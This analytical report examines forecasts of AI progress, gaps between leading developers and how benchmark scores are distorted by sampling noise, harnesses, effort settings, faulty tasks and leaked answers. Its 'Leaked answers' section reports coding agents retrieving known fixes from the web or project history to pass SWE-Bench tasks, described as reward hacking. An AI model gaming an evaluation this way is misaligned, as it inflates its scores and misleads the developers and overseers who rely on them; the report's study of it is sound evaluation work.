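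The choice of benchmark can also determine whether forecasts are too high or too low. Models start near zero on a new, very hard test, so a forecaster who expects slow progress has little room to guess too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the best announced score was already about 72% when AI Digest ran its survey, and it reached 80.9% by the end of the year. A forecast of at least 72% could therefore be at most about nine points too low but up to 19 points too high.

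The evidence is too limited to support the claim that experts overestimate practical effects. The table shows one overestimate and one underestimate of these effects. Other people also underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, but all their forecasts depend on the same METR estimate, so they don't add independent cases. Questions about practical effects also seldom resolve cleanly. A leaderboard can settle a benchmark question in a minute, but METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still disagreed about the answer.

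### Can AI systems forecast better?

AI systems have become competitive with human forecasters on general questions, such as those about politics and economics, but it is disputed whether they match the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its public test. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, objects that forecasters on the test's market questions receive the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed professional forecasters in four consecutive quarterly comparisons ending in mid-2025, and that three of the four gaps were statistically significant.

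Questions about scientific progress seem harder for AI forecasters. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, which technical approach would achieve it and when it would appear.

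The models were right on 45% to 53% of the yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. Always answering no would have been right on 57%. GPT-5.4, the strongest model on most other tasks, got 49% of roughly 1,800 questions right. If those questions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 51%, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for the poor result. GPT-5.4 did much better at choosing the right approach from four options, scoring 79%. Across all six models, accuracy on that task was lower for AI research (53%) than for biology (64%).

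The models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. For example, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026. Every model predicted that the best score would reach 83% after May, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% that month.

The design exaggerates this lateness because every scored date question concerns something that had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster in 2024 would have expected many such advances to take longer or never happen, so their forecasts would look too late for the ones that did happen. The OSWorld question is fairer, because Wu and colleagues wrote it before anyone knew the answer, but it is only one question.

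Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 events in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. Treating the events as 100 independent questions gives rough 95% intervals of 64% to 82% for people and 43% to 62% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would do against current models.

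Models make the opposite mistake on some growing series of numbers. Merrill and colleagues had about 28 models forecast series that grow faster than a straight line and may suddenly stop growing, then compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a simulated strategy game, models with higher scores were more accurate over short periods (a correlation of 0.67) but less accurate over the longest ones (−0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). The higher-scoring models extended the growth more confidently, so they made larger errors when it ended.

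In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. It noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Stronger models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions from the strategy game, so a leaderboard based on such questions would not have shown the problem.

Merrill and colleagues' data series come from games, epidemics, house prices and inflation. The time-horizon trend is similarly exponential, though, and some forecasters expect it to slow. A slowdown would cause smaller forecast errors than a collapse in prices, but the same overconfidence would make a model's upper estimates too high.

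Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, study a narrower task that matters to developers. They showed language models the first 20% of 682 training runs, along with each run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The skill score compares each forecast with simply repeating the last value:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / error from repeating the last value)

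A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than repeating the last observed value scores 0. On smooth curves of training loss, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, slightly above the best curve-fitting method's 0.62. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

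The models lost this advantage when they forecast the progress of AI agents doing research. Here each curve showed the best score an agent had reached so far on a task. For single runs, skill was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval −0.45 to 0.17) and −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 (−0.26 to 0.14), so neither improved on repeating the last value. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings increased its error by 27%.

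These curves stay flat for long stretches and then jump, and the models kept predicting gains that didn't happen. Record scores on public benchmarks also stay flat between model releases and then jump, so models may make the same mistake when forecasting them.

Several runs of the same task were more informative. Given the first 20% of every run, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tasks by how much improvement was still to come, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 (0.55 to 0.85) with the true ranking. The best method without a language model reached 0.54 (0.36 to 0.71). A developer could use such rankings to choose tasks for its next agent runs. Outsiders seldom see the early part of a frontier developer's curves, so they have much less data to give a model.

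## How far apart are the leading developers?

There are two ways to measure how far one developer is behind another. The score gap is the difference between their best models' scores on a benchmark or index. The time lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a given score and the follower matching it. A developer can fall further behind on one measure while catching up on the other.

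### Score gap and time lag on a step chart

On a chart of Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores over time, each developer's best score so far forms a staircase, flat between releases and rising whenever a better model comes out. The score gap on a given day is the vertical distance between two staircases. The time lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's staircase on that day back to the point where the leader's staircase rose above the same level.

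One example is the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. This comparison uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and leaves out OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions.

| Release date | Developer | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.27 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147.15 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.89 |
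| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 153.72 |

On 23 November, Anthropic's best model, Sonnet 4.5, scored 2.85 points below GPT-5. OpenAI had passed Sonnet 4.5's score with o3 in April, so Anthropic was just over seven months behind. By 11 December both companies had released a better model, and the score gap had grown to 3.83 points. But OpenAI had first passed the score of Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.5, with GPT-5 in August, so the lag had shrunk to just over four months.

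The example also shows how unstable a time lag can be. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.12 points more than Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.2 points higher, the lag on 23 November would have been measured from GPT-5's release and would have been three and a half months. Epoch AI's intervals for o3 and Sonnet 4.5 are each nine or ten points wide, so a difference of 0.12 is almost no evidence about which model is better.

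### Standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table lists the best score published for each developer.

| Developer | Model | Intelligence Index v5 | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
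| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 17 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 18 November |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 27 October |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 27 October |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 27 October |

Fable's score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Neon's from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57. The Chinese models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' October announcement (2026).

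Meta and xAI are harder to place. In October the top five models Artificial Analysis had tested all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50, so no tested Meta or xAI model scored above 50. Meta's Muse Ember, a cheap model released in November, scored 36, but it isn't the company's strongest. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 matched o3 on the ECI, at 147.4.

OpenAI's three-point gap to Anthropic on 17 November corresponds to a lag of less than three weeks. Anthropic's best model scored 58 on 27 October, so the company passed 62 only when it released Fable 5.2 in November.

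The gap also depends on how much computation each model may use. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its maximum effort setting. Zvi reports that it ties with Astra at 62 at the next setting down, "xhigh", and that the two models are level on the ECI. Anthropic's lead at the end of November therefore holds on only one index, and only at the maximum setting.

### Different leaders on coding and agentic benchmarks

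Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Neon at 59 on its Coding Agent Index on 18 November, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 58, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 55. Each model ran in its own developer's harness. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives the score as 58.6 and claims first place. If the Claude scores are rounded in the usual way, Neon leads by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The models differ much more in cost per task, which was $6.86 for Neon, $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

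In OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same on this index as GPT-6 Astra, even though it gained five points on the Intelligence Index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

Meta has been closer to the lead in coding than in general ability. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 70 on the Coding Agent Index and GPT-6 Astra 67, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 about level with Astra. Those scores aren't comparable with November's, since Fable 5.1's successor now has 58.

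Individual benchmarks separate the developers more clearly. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and an agent succeeds only if its change is good enough for a project's maintainer to accept. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. Artificial Analysis reported these scores on 27 October:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
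|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | at most 28% | 34% |

Anthropic led FrontierCode by four points, or about five tasks, and OpenAI led Terminal-Bench-Science by four points, or about three tasks. FrontierCode counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, so Anthropic's lead there amounted to only 0.6 points on the index.

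Three weeks later, Google reported that Gemini 4 Neon scored 46.2% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 70.5% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Those scores would put Google level with Anthropic on FrontierCode 2.0 and ahead of both companies' October models on Terminal-Bench-Science. By then, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked first on Terminal-Bench-Science the day before it reported on Neon.

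The two Chinese models were much further behind on Terminal-Bench-Science than on FrontierCode. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, yet it came first among all the models tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of general terminal tasks, with 67%. The gap that matters to a buyer therefore depends on whether they need an agent for scientific or general terminal work.

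The overall score on a benchmark that covers many professions can hide differences between fields. GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. Astra's largest gain was on alignment tasks, where it scored 37.6% against 9.3% for Fable 5.2, the previous best. The testers, quoted by Zvi, attribute this to Astra asking for permission before acting and not leaking personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. If the eleven fields counted equally, alignment alone would add 2.6 points to Astra's overall score relative to Fable 5.2.

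### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Most studies of time lag compare groups of developers. They often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months and eight points for the year so far, with a 90% interval of seven to eleven points.

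The points and the months in the May estimate do not seem to match. The ECI frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so eight points should take

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

to make up. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models, it would be 6.9 months.

Epoch AI calculated its four-month lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available, found the latest earlier date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it, and counted the days since. The lag is the average of these counts.

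The word "significantly" accounts for most of the difference. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers drew many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each one. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so it could be behind in up to 95% of them and still count as having caught up.

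When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months from the conversion. The 5% rule shortens the lag by two months. At 15 points a year, that is like adding 2.5 points to the open-weight models' scores.

Rounding could explain the small remaining difference. It could also arise because the conversion assumes the frontier rises in a straight line, when it actually rises in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions again, the frontier stood at GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, on 18 November. A straight line between those two releases would have passed 151.6 in late September. On the step chart, the frontier didn't pass it until November, so Kimi K2.6's lag is about eight weeks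 shorter.

The newest frontier model that an open-weight model might plausibly equal is roughly four months old, and the newest that it probably equals is six months old. The six-month figure is closer to the natural meaning of "caught up".

The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence of a real change, because the first estimate is an average over almost three years and the second over five months. The scale of the index also changed between the two estimates, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in. In October 2025, Epoch AI described seven points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which was 5.8 points in its table at the time. In the May 2026 table, the same two models are 2.7 points apart. Stretching the scale affects a time lag less, because it changes the distances between models but not when they were released.

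Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimates may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. Artificial Analysis' switch to version 5, which relies more on private tests, is consistent with the first reason. The open-weight gap was three points on the old version. On the new one, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet released, was 12 points. For models whose weights were already available to download, the gap was 26 points.

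### Chinese and US developers

Since 2023, every model at the ECI frontier has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

This lag is more than twice the three months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models over much of the same period, although today's leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. One reason is that Meta used to be a strong competitor in open models. In the October 2025 table, its Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, scores 128.1, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released the month before, scores 125.5. Releases like Meta's shortened the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. If the two studies also used different rules for deciding when a model had caught up, that could explain part of the difference, as the gap between four months and six shows.

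The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the lag at six to ten months.

The institute found a shrinking lag, while Epoch AI found a slightly growing one. Both could be right, because cyber tasks are a small part of what the ECI covers and Chinese developers may have improved faster on them than on mathematics or general knowledge. The institute's two ranges also overlap at six to seven months, so the lag may have shrunk less than the change in the ranges suggests.

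Estimates of the gap can depend more on the measure used than on the period studied. The research programme SPAR (2026) compared US and Chinese models on three measures in March 2026 and found that the largest estimate of the gap was nearly five times the smallest. It still concluded that the gap had narrowed substantially since 2023.

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* goes further and describes the gap between the best US and Chinese models as closed, based on a 2.7% difference in Elo rating on a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences. A percentage of an Elo rating has no fixed meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the top rating were 1,500, a difference of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the leading model's answer 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the difference to 1.6% without changing that 56%.

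A 56% preference is a small advantage, so the models are close on this measure. But people comparing answers to everyday questions may not notice a difference in ability that determines whether an agent can finish a long research task. On Terminal-Bench-Science in October, the best US model solved almost twice as many tasks as the best Chinese one. The Stanford result is better evidence that the gap has closed in ordinary conversation than in agent tasks.

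### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leading model stayed in first place for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months.

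These are changes between models, which can come from the same company. The ECI record passed from OpenAI's o1-mini to o1, then to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then to OpenAI's o3, o3-pro and GPT-5. Only two of those five changes put a different developer in first place. The median of seven weeks therefore understates how long a company typically leads.

Some changes of lead on a step chart are too small to show which model was more capable. In the May 2026 table, GPT-5.2 is 0.27 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three weeks earlier. That gap is about a week of progress at 15 points a year, and the uncertainty interval for each model's score is about ten points wide.

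The lead on the Intelligence Index has changed even faster in recent weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on 27 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it, and by 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Carbon. An article that correctly named the leader could have been out of date within three weeks.

A claim that a developer is ahead therefore needs a date, the version of the index and the models' effort settings. Even then, it is often easier to defend a claim that a group of developers leads than that one does. In late November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of one another on the Intelligence Index, and each led a recent benchmark. Google scored 15 points above Moonshot AI's October score, a much larger gap than any among the three, although Moonshot AI may have improved its model since.

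The order within the leading group also depends on when each company releases its models. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, included three models that were not yet public. If OpenAI or Google had similar unreleased models, the public rankings could not show which company was ahead.

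## How much of a benchmark gap comes from the way it is measured?

Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on the Intelligence Index in November. Chance, test settings, faulty tasks and leaked answers can all produce gaps at least that large, so the lead does not by itself show that Fable is the better model.

### Sampling error

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the many its designers could have chosen, and a different sample would give a different score. For a model that solves a share p of N tasks, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is

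√(p × (1 − p) / N)

which is 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 tasks. The difference between two models' scores varies more than either score does. If the two errors are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / N)

or 5.0 points in this case. Two equally good models could easily end up four points apart.

This formula treats the models as if they had taken separate tests. Usually they attempt the same tasks, and a task that both solve or both fail doesn't affect the difference. For two closely matched models that get different results on a share d of the tasks, the margin is

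1.96 × √(d / N)

When d is 10%, the margin falls to 2.8 points. Readers who see only the total scores can't calculate d, so they have to use the wider margin.

Agents also get different results when they repeat a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. With that much variation, the margin on the difference between two single runs of the same agent is 4.2 points, which corresponds to different results on more than 20% of tasks. The 10% in the example above is therefore probably too low unless testers average several runs.

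This noise alone can put one model ahead of the others. If five equally good models were each tested once, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top score would on average be one point above the second.

Margins are much wider on small benchmarks. For two models near 50% on 70 tasks, the independent margin is about 17 points. Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI led Anthropic by four points in October, is that size. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, but this helps only a little because repeats don't add new tasks. If each model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, three runs reduce the margin only from 17 points to 15. For someone who cares only about these 70 tasks, and not about scientific work in general, the margin would be 5.5 points, which is still larger than OpenAI's lead.

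Combining benchmarks into an index averages out some of the noise, but half of the Intelligence Index comes from four tests with only 40 to 132 tasks each. If two models score near 50% on all four, and each task counts as a single run, the margin of error on the difference between their index scores is about four points from those tests alone. If the models get different results on 20% of the tasks, the margin is 2.6 points. Repeated runs reduce both figures somewhat, and the other five tests increase them slightly. Fable's three-point lead over Astra is therefore about as large as the margin of error.

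### Harness and effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. Scores depend partly on how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

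The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons. Raising it from low to maximum increased Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the adapter. Because the harness's effect depends on the effort setting, forecasters can't correct for a harness by adding a fixed number of points.

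Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of 92 points. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and the difference between the two models on that harness was 55 points.

OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings customers get in its products. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows like-for-like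 comparisons, but now publishes scores from both setups.

OpenAI's argument makes sense if the goal is to learn what Astra can do in practice, but to compare developers, testers would have to give every rival an equally well-adapted harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, has made an unverified claim that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, against 30.16% officially. If that is right, Astra's 33-point lead over Opus 5 on the Standard harness disappears when both models have better software. But the test is then saturated and can't show which model is stronger.

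Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. The Center for AI Safety ran models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks with a plain command-line harness. It also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores reported by each developer | 57.7% | 53.4% | OpenAI, 4.3 points |
| Independent run, Codex for GPT-5.4 and plain harness for Opus | 54.7% | 56.7% | Anthropic, 2.0 points |
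| Independent run, plain harness for both | 50.5% | 56.7% | Anthropic, 6.2 points |

If the scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on a difference between two of them is about five points, so chance could explain the 2.0-point lead but probably not the full 10.5-point swing between the first row and the last. The plain harness may not be neutral either. GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, scored 37.4% with it and 52.1% with Codex, presumably because OpenAI trains its models to work with Codex's tools.

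Effort settings affect scores as much as harnesses do. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. That 23-point range is almost six times the four points that separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late November. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the earlier Opus 5's scores on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, spanned 407 Elo points across effort settings. The highest setting used about eight times as many output tokens as the lowest. At that gap, graders would prefer the high-effort work about 91% of the time. Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 on the same test by 114 points, which means graders would prefer its work 66% of the time.

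### Machines and graders

An agent that writes and runs programs can also score higher on a better computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the limits on memory and processing power, in six steps from the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. The score was six points higher without limits than with the strictest ones.

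The gain came partly from fewer infrastructure errors and partly from approaches that the extra resources made possible. Under strict limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, many because a brief spike in memory use shut down the container. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1% but hardly raised the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further cut errors by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost four, because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

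A difference in computing resources affects the gap between developers if they test on different machines or if their models approach tasks differently. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour the second group even if all the models are equally good at statistics.

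Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems run ten times each. It recommends being sceptical of leads under three points unless the testers document and match their set-ups. The effect held across several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't tested rigorously whether its size is the same for competitors' models. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but didn't measure this.

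Technical problems can change which tasks count toward a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 tasks could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

When software can't mark work as right or wrong, the grader may be another language model, which could favour answers from its own family. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce this bias. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, and its scale spans 2,000 Elo points. A bias of 100 Elo points would therefore move a model's index score by 0.75 points, a quarter of Fable's lead over Astra.

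### Faulty tasks

Some tasks are so badly designed that a correct answer fails or an incomplete one passes. OpenAI examined the first problem in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

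In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one task from the Python tool Pylint asks for a change in how the tool draws diagrams, but its hidden tests look for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

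OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84% without outside information. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Either many of these tasks were merely difficult, or the model knew or guessed details missing from the instructions.

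OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, while five engineers reviewed each task separately and found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so they would have missed any faults there.

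Human reviewers were especially likely to find tests too lenient, judging this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Faulty tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them.

Their effect on a gap depends on how the two models do on them. If a share f of the tasks is faulty,

measured gap = (1 − f) × gap on sound tasks + f × gap on faulty tasks

If both models fail every faulty task, or both pass every one, those tasks add nothing to the gap between the models, so the measured gap shrinks. With 30% faulty tasks, a true gap of ten points becomes seven. The ranking can reverse if one model is better at passing faulty tasks, for instance because it has memorized the names the original programmers chose. With the same 30% share, if model A leads model B by five points on the sound tasks but trails by 20 on the faulty ones, B leads by 2.5 points overall.

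The formula also helps in judging real gaps. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%. The broken tasks could explain the whole 15.4-point lead only if Fable's solve rate on them were 51 percentage points higher than Sol's. Random faults are unlikely to produce such a large difference, though access to the answers could.

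### Leaked answers

The original fixes for SWE-bench's tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. To look for this contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns. All three reproduced an original fix or the wording of a task in some cases. GPT-5 had the answers while asking, so a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

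GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the instructions didn't ask for and that first appeared in a later version of the software. But OpenAI published examples of contamination rather than a rate for each model, so its audit can't show which developer gained most from it.

Agents can also find answers during the test by searching the web or a project's stored history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own competing model. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, it had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is much smaller than the share of retrieved answers, which suggests Opus 4.8 could have solved most of those tasks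 without looking up the fix.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Ordinary harness | Restricted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

The restrictions reduced Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 from 13.4 points to 7.6 and moved Opus 4.6 from behind GPT-5.5 to ahead of it. They also reduced the apparent gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 from 6.4 points to 1.6. A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores without the restrictions would have mistaken improvement at finding answers for improvement at programming.

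Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after also finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Public and private tests

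Testers can keep tasks private so that developers can't train on them. If public scores are inflated more for some developers than for others, the gaps between developers should change on private tests. The gap between open-weight and closed models does appear to be wider on private tests. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. These estimates come from about 110 cases in which a closed model reached a certain score and an open one later matched it.

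These estimates have several weaknesses. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category are private, so the private group differs from the public one in subject as well as secrecy. Some benchmarks counted as private are only partly so, and developers reported many of the older scores themselves. To keep the tasks secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform slightly worse than the originals. That would make the measured gap on private benchmarks too large.

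Artificial Analysis has also moved towards private tests. In September it doubled their share of its Intelligence Index to 40%, with the stated aim of making gaming harder (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised the share to about 60%, and the gap between the best closed model and the best model from an open developer grew from three points to 12.

The nine extra points don't measure the effect of privacy alone, because the new version also changed the subjects, the difficulty and the scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the August version (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but 44 on a later one, also according to Artificial Analysis. Overall scores can also depend heavily on how much each category counts. On version 5, for example, Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for office work and 13.0 for science.

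Contamination could explain why gaps are wider on private benchmarks, if open developers' training data contain more of the public tasks. But most of the direct evidence of leaked answers cited above concerns closed models. If contamination helps closed models as much as open ones, it need not affect the gap.

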